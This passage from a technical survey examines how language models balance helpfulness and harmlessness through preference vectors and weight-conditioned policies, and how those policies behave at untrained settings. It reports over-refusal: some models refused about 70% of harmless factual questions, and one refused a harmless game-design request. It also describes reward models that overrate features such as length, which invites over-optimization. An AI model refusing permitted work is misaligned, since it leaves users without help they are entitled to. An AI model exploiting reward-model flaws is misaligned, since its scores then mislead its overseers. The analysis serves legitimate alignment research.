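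The vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness had cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.40, so moving toward harmlessness also moves the model partly toward helpfulness. This fits the PEO result in which the harmlessness specialist also gained helpfulness. With all four factors set to 1, adding vectors for honesty and psychological support lowered the smallest model's helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67, though both stayed above the SFT model's scores.

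Liang and colleagues measured refusals by asking each model 817 ordinary factual questions from TruthfulQA and having GPT-4o rate how far each response refused to answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also built vectors from models trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that maximizes a separate reward model's score. The table gives results with every η set to 1. Higher helpfulness and harmlessness scores are better.

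| Model | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | DPO | 1.39 | 3.59 | 16.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | PPO | 1.89 | 5.48 | 70.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 1.34 | 2.47 | 26.3% |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.32 | 3.11 | 82.5% |

For both Llama models, the PPO vectors had the highest reward scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, yet the models refused about 70% of harmless questions. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on data similar to that used for the reward model that scored PEO, so a high score from such a model is weak evidence about over-refusal. The scores and refusal rates came from different prompts, and the reward model may also give high scores to polite, detailed refusals.

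A second result suggests that the PPO vectors were poor directions to amplify. Across random seeds, the PPO updates toward and away from helpfulness had cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.87, but the difference between the two updates had a similarity of only 0.26. The two updates evidently shared most of their changes, so subtracting one from the other removed those changes and left mainly differences between runs. The DPO vectors on the same model had similarities above 0.99, so their direction, at least, doesn't depend on the seed.

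Even with DPO, refusal rates of 10% to 26% are high for factual questions. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rates were 6.5% and 6.7% for two other DPO-based methods and about 20% for two reinforcement-learning methods. The comparison doesn't include the SFT model, so it's unclear how many refusals the vectors added. In one published example, a user asks how to design the escape in a game about robbing a shop. The SFT model suggests ways to slip past the staff, but the model with both vectors replies, "You cannot design a game which involves any form of cruel behaviour."

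The evidence for a real gain is stronger here than for PEO because Liang and colleagues also used judges unconnected with the training data. GPT-4o rated the DPO-vector models the most helpful on all three base models. It rated the reinforcement-learning methods more harmless than the vector models on two base models, but on the third, LLaMA-3.2-3B, only *Rewarded soups* was more harmless. In blind comparisons, human raters preferred the vector model's answers to those of other methods 77.5% of the time for helpfulness and 52.2% for harmlessness. The raters were student volunteers, and the question sets were small. GPT-4o's judgments also differed from theirs. For example, GPT-4o approved of an answer that called it "unethical and illegal" to make a former partner regret a breakup, while the human raters did not.

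Larger factors brought little further benefit. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues tried combinations of factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and found mild trade-offs between the two qualities. When they raised both factors together, the scores peaked near 1, and performance on commonsense questions held up over a moderate range of factors. They measured refusals only at 1, so larger factors could still over-optimize one term. Repeating the 817 questions at 1.25 and 1.5 would require no new training.

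## Policies conditioned on trade-off weights they were not trained on

With preference vectors, a user sets the balance between rewards by rescaling updates after training. A weight-conditioned policy instead takes that balance as an input, which for two rewards is a pair w = (w₁, w₂). Developers normally train on non-negative weights that sum to 1. This set is called the simplex, and for two rewards it is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A user can still enter weights outside this segment later, such as (1.5, −0.5), and the result depends on how the model receives them.

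### Three ways to give a model the weights

The simplest way to condition a policy on a trade-off is to write the desired setting into the prompt. Rewards-in-Context (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores a collection of responses with several reward models, adds the scores to the prompts, and fine-tunes the model to produce the matching responses. To use the model, a developer converts the desired weights into target scores. Lee, Cho and Park point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) that this conversion requires knowing the range of each reward in advance. Their method, MAESTRO, puts the weights themselves in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and uses reinforcement learning to maximize the weighted sum of rewards.

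The weights can also act as coefficients on parts of the network. In Panacea, by Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), each weight scales one direction of a low-rank adapter. Conditional Language Policy, by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), mixes several versions of selected parameters in proportion to the weights, and also has a variant that uses the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, use an especially simple form. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the base weights θ₀ and trains one adapter per reward, so that

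θ(w) = θ₀ + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂.

During training, the same w selects the mixture that writes the responses and sets how much each reward counts in the update.

The remaining option is a small learned network that converts the setting into coefficients. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to control caution. The setting is a risk level between 0 and 1, which determines how many of the worst responses training tries to improve. At 0.1, training concentrates on the worst tenth of responses to each prompt, while at 1 it raises the average over all of them. The network turns the risk level into five coefficients for mixing five adapters.

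### What each design does with an unusual setting

When the weights are coefficients on adapters, an unusual setting is weight extrapolation. At (1.5, −0.5), the LambdaMix formula gives θ₀ + 1.5Δ₁ − 0.5Δ₂, which is the model at λ = 1.5 on the line from the second corner through the first. At (1.5, 0), it gives an ExPO step from the base model. Using c for half the sum of the two adapters and d for half their difference, as in the style experiments, the formula becomes

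θ(w) = θ₀ + (w₁+w₂)c + (w₁−w₂)d.

On the simplex, the shared part c always has a strength of 1, and the strength of the contrast d varies between −1 and 1. Training on the simplex therefore does not cover a setting of (1.5, −0.5), which raises the contrast to twice its maximum strength, or (1, 1), which removes the contrast and doubles the shared part.

Combining whole parameters as w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ gives the same model as adding the weighted updates to θ₀ as long as the trade-off weights sum to 1. At (1, 1), the first formula includes 2θ₀ instead of θ₀. Doubling the base parameters in the affected layers would probably ruin the model, so a developer should check which formula the code uses before trying trade-off weights that don't sum to 1.

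Prompting changes only the input text, not the network's weights. Training determines what the model should do at "80%" but doesn't constrain what it does at "150%". One model might continue the trend, another might treat every number above 100% as 100%, and a third might ignore an instruction that looks like a mistake. All three could have the same training loss. Pretraining may favour the first behaviour, since ordinary text often uses "150%" to mean more than the full amount, but a bare "1.5" after the name of a reward conveys that meaning less strongly.

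A learned network also leaves the out-of-range response unconstrained by training, but its architecture can limit what happens. For a risk level a, Liu and colleagues compute the coefficients as

m = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁a + b₁) + b₂).

The softmax function keeps the coefficients positive and makes them sum to 1, so no risk level can push the mixture outside the region between the five adapters. The tanh function also levels off, with tanh(3a) equal to 0.905 at a = 0.5, 0.984 at 0.8 and almost exactly 1 at 5, so extreme inputs should lead to a fixed mixture. This makes a collapse less likely than with unlimited coefficients, although training may never have used that mixture.

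### Four meanings of "outside"

A setting can be new to the model in several ways, which the literature doesn't always separate.

| Type of setting | Example with two rewards | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Untried weights inside the simplex | (0.37, 0.63), after training in steps of 0.1 | Between trained settings |
| Corners left out of training | (1, 0), after training with w₁ from 0.2 to 0.8 | A valid trade-off more extreme than any trained one |
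| Negative weights or a sum above 1 | (1.5, −0.5) or (1, 1) | Outside the simplex |
| Target scores above the data | A helpfulness score of 5, when the best response in the data scored 3 | No example of success |

The ideal-policy formula gives the first three cases a clear meaning even where the model has learned nothing about them. A negative weight means the policy should score lower on that reward, and a larger total weight means a weaker KL penalty. But a target score higher than any in the data may have no solution, because there may be no response that would earn it.

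### The argument from the corners

He, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Model for All* that extrapolation does not apply to their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which puts the weights in the prompt. They trained it on Llama-2-7B with eleven settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They reason that the convex hull of the corners (the settings that put all the weight on one objective) is the whole simplex of valid settings, because every valid setting is a weighted average of the corners. If training includes the corners, testing any other valid setting is therefore interpolation.

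The geometric argument is correct, but it covers only untried weights inside the simplex. If training leaves out the corners, the hull of the training weights is smaller than the simplex, and the corners lie outside it. Negative weights and weights that sum to more than one are invalid by definition, but a user can still enter them and the model will still respond. The argument also doesn't apply to target scores, because they don't form a simplex.

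One of He and colleagues' own experiments doesn't meet the condition about corners. In a simple simulation of a fisherman who divides his time between catching fish and gathering wood, they trained with weights on wood from 0.1 to 0.9. Testing at 0 or 1 would have required extrapolation, but they report results only for the trained range.

Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A model trained only at the two corners would meet that condition for every weighting between them without having been trained on any compromise. An example similar to one from Liu and colleagues shows the difficulty for methods that mix two models' outputs. Suppose one model gives a cautious answer 98% of the time, another gives a reckless answer 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. An equal mix of their log-probabilities produces the balanced answer only about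 5% of the time. A model trained on intermediate weightings can learn to give that answer much more often.

To test MOC on weights it was not trained on, He and colleagues drew four groups of whole numbers from 1 to 100 and divided each number by 100 to get w₁. They compared MOC with Rewards-in-Context on hypervolume and Kendall's tau. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that at least one tested setting equals or beats, so larger is better. Kendall's tau measures how closely the balance of scores follows the order of the weights, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The table lists the four groups in order.

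| Rewards | Method | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | MOC | 17.0, 19.7, 17.4, 19.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Rewards-in-Context | 16.7, 16.3, 16.3, 16.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | MOC | 15.0, 14.1, 13.3, 15.6 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Rewards-in-Context | 9.5, 10.4, 9.3, 9.7 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 |

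MOC scored better on hypervolume in every group and never got the order wrong. The trained settings were 0.1 apart, so no test weight was more than 0.05 from one of them. The results are therefore good evidence of interpolation over short distances, but they don't test whether MOC can cope with preferences that differ significantly from those in training, as He et al. suggest.

They also report no significant loss of quality on weights not used in training. This is harder to verify because they warn that the hypervolumes for these weights are not comparable with those for the weights used in training. A perfect Kendall's tau requires only the correct order, so a model whose scores barely changed could also achieve it.

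### When training leaves out the corners

Lee and colleagues come close to testing what happens when training leaves out the corners of the simplex, where one reward gets all the weight. They drew training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters control how often it produces balanced or extreme weights. With parameters (5, 5), about 0.2% of draws put more than 90% of the weight on one reward, compared with about 41% with (0.5, 0.5).

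Training mostly on balanced weights was sufficient for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it collapsed the range of available trade-offs, and training on more extreme weights restored that range. Success at extreme weights for one pair of objectives is therefore weak evidence about another pair. Extreme weights were rare in training but not absent, so a model trained without them might do worse.

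During training, MAESTRO shifts the distribution of trade-off weights toward those where the current policy performs worst. This may improve performance at the corners of the simplex, but it can't train the policy on negative weights or on weights that sum to more than one, because weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution are never negative and always sum to one.

Liu and colleagues ran a stricter test with risk levels. They trained one version of their model at levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and tested it at 0.6 and 0.8. The test is similar to leaving out a corner because 0.8 is a valid setting beyond the trained range, although a risk level is not a trade-off weight. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and prompts from a safety dataset. The risk level sets the share of worst responses whose rewards are averaged to give the score, so higher scores are better. The table also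 includes two models that Liu and colleagues trained with an older method at a single fixed risk level.

| Model | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned, trained from 0.1 to 0.5 | 8.99 | 9.01 |
| Conditioned, trained from 0.1 to 0.9 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 8.87 | 9.10 |

Going beyond the trained range lowered the score by 0.09 points at 0.6 and 0.18 at 0.8, less than the standard deviation of about 0.2 across five random seeds. The fixed models make these small drops much less convincing as evidence of successful extrapolation. The one trained at 0.1 takes no setting, yet it scored slightly higher than the extrapolating model at both levels. A conditioned model could therefore have done just as well without responding to the new settings. The small rise from 8.99 to 9.01 doesn't show a response to the setting either, since averaging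 over more of the better responses raises the score even if the outputs stay the same.

A more informative test would vary the risk level given to the model while always scoring the same share of its responses. Liu and colleagues did this for the model trained on the full range. The average reward among the worst fifth of responses fell from 8.55 at a risk level of 0.16 to 6.12 at 0.46, so the risk level had an effect inside the range. Running the same test on the model trained only up to 0.5 would show whether its behaviour kept changing at 0.6 and 0.8 or levelled off.

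The test also went only toward less caution. For safety, levels below 0.1 would be more interesting, and Liu and colleagues note that work on energy systems often uses values from 0.01 to 0.1. Their theoretical guarantee doesn't extend that far. For untried levels between the lowest and highest trained ones, it limits the shortfall from the best possible score to

ε + 2Lh,

where ε is the largest shortfall at the trained levels, h is the largest gap between them, and L limits how fast the score can change. L is inversely proportional to the lowest level covered, so extending the range from 0.1 to 0.01 would make it ten times as large if nothing else changed. Measurement would also be harder. Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt, so the worst 1% would be a single response.

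LambdaMix could provide another test. It begins training at (0.5, 0.5) and gradually adds more extreme weights. Scoring the model on each new weight just before training on it would measure short-range extrapolation with almost no extra compute.

### Negative weights and larger totals

Karouzos and Aletras evaluate the conditional policies, including LambdaMix, with w₁ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and w₂ = 1 − w₁. Panacea, Conditional Language Policy and MOC also seem to have no reported results with negative weights or weights that sum to more than 1. The most relevant evidence is that the separately trained style and coding specialists tolerated modest extrapolation.

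Those results may not carry over to LambdaMix, where each adapter can learn from both rewards because the model generates and updates under mixtures of the two. The first adapter is therefore not simply a helpfulness update, and the contrast between jointly trained adapters could be larger or smaller than the contrast between two specialists. Finding the stable range would require testing new coefficients but no further training.

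Results inside the simplex give some idea of how strongly each design might respond to weights outside it. Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with four conditioned baselines on Qwen3.5-9B. Among the baselines, the prompt-based version of Conditional Language Policy responded most to changes in the weights. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average score across the eleven settings, and the number of times a score fell when its own weight rose.

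| Method | Range, helpfulness | Range, harmlessness | Falls, helpfulness | Falls, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt-based | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3 | 2 |

If each trend continued at roughly its own average rate, raising w₁ from 1 to 1.5 would add almost a full point of helpfulness with LambdaMix but only about 0.15 with the prompt. The prompt-based model's outputs barely changed with the weight within the trained range, so there is little reason to expect a clear response beyond it. LambdaMix's stronger response makes extrapolation both more promising and riskier, because the same change in w moves its outputs further.

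Prompts aren't always ignored, however. Karouzos and Aletras adapted the baselines to their own training method, and other versions might respond more to prompts. He and colleagues got a consistent ordering from prompts, and Lee and colleagues report that a single prompt-conditioned model can cover the trade-offs well when the weights are chosen adaptively during training. But Liu and colleagues also found that prompts gave weaker control than adapters.

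In MOC, an out-of-range weight would also act partly as a target score, because the training objective penalizes the model when its average rewards are too far from the weights w. MOC first rescales each reward so that an average response has a value of 1 and one standard deviation equals 0.5. A weight of 1 therefore corresponds to an average score, 0 to two standard deviations below average, and 1.5 to one above. Another part of the objective pushes the weighted rewards upward, so the model does not have to match these targets. A user who entered 1.5 would be asking for both a new trade-off and a higher score, and it would be difficult to tell which had caused a change in the output.

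Sometimes a model's behavior should stay the same when the trade-off weights become more extreme. In the fisherman simulation, each episode has 200 steps, and each step has a 50% chance of yielding whichever item the fisherman is looking for, so the expected total is 100 items however he divides his time. To maximize the weighted sum of wood and fish, he should gather only wood whenever wood has the larger weight. The best policy at (0.6, 0.4), with the weight for wood listed first, is therefore also the best policy at (1.5, −0.5). If behavior doesn't change beyond (1, 0), it can mean that the model ignored the weights or that no more of the favored reward was available, and a good test has to distinguish the two.

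### Asking for a score higher than any in the data

Rewards-in-Context resembles an older approach to games and robot control, in which a policy takes a desired return (the total reward in an episode) as input. Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains on recorded episodes. At each step, the model receives the recent history and the reward still to come in that episode, and learns to predict the recorded action. At test time, a developer enters a high return, and the model chooses actions that should lead to it.

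Chen, Lu and colleagues also asked the model for returns above the best episode in the data. On the Atari game Seaquest, the model then scored higher than any episode in the data, and they concluded that it can sometimes extrapolate. The higher scores would be a real improvement, because they come from the game itself.

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nguyen, Zheng and Grover found that the performance of return-conditioned policies can drop sharply when the requested return is higher than any in the data. Their remedy gives high-return episodes more weight in training and encourages the policy to stay close to recorded behaviour when the target is too high. Performance then levels off at unfamiliar targets, which avoids the sharp drop but gives up much of the hoped-for gain.

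Theory gives no general reason to expect extrapolation. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives a performance guarantee that requires the requested return to occur often enough in the data, so it doesn't cover unseen returns. The guarantee also requires the environment to be nearly deterministic, because otherwise a high return may reflect luck.

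Suppose one action always earns 6 points, and another earns 10 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Every recorded episode that earned 10 points used the second action, so a policy given a target of 10 will choose it and earn 1 point on average, while a policy given a target of 6 will earn 6. Here, a higher target lowers the average score even within the range of the data. No recorded episode matches a target of 12, so the result depends entirely on how the network generalizes.

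For language models, errors in the reward model can play the same role as luck. Some responses earn top scores because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates a feature such as length. A model that learns to associate high scores with both quality and the overrated feature may over-optimize when a user asks for a still higher score, producing more of that feature.

Rewards-in-Context normally avoids this situation because it converts the user's weights into scores within a known range. A user would have to bypass the conversion and enter a higher score directly, and there seem to be no reported results from doing so.
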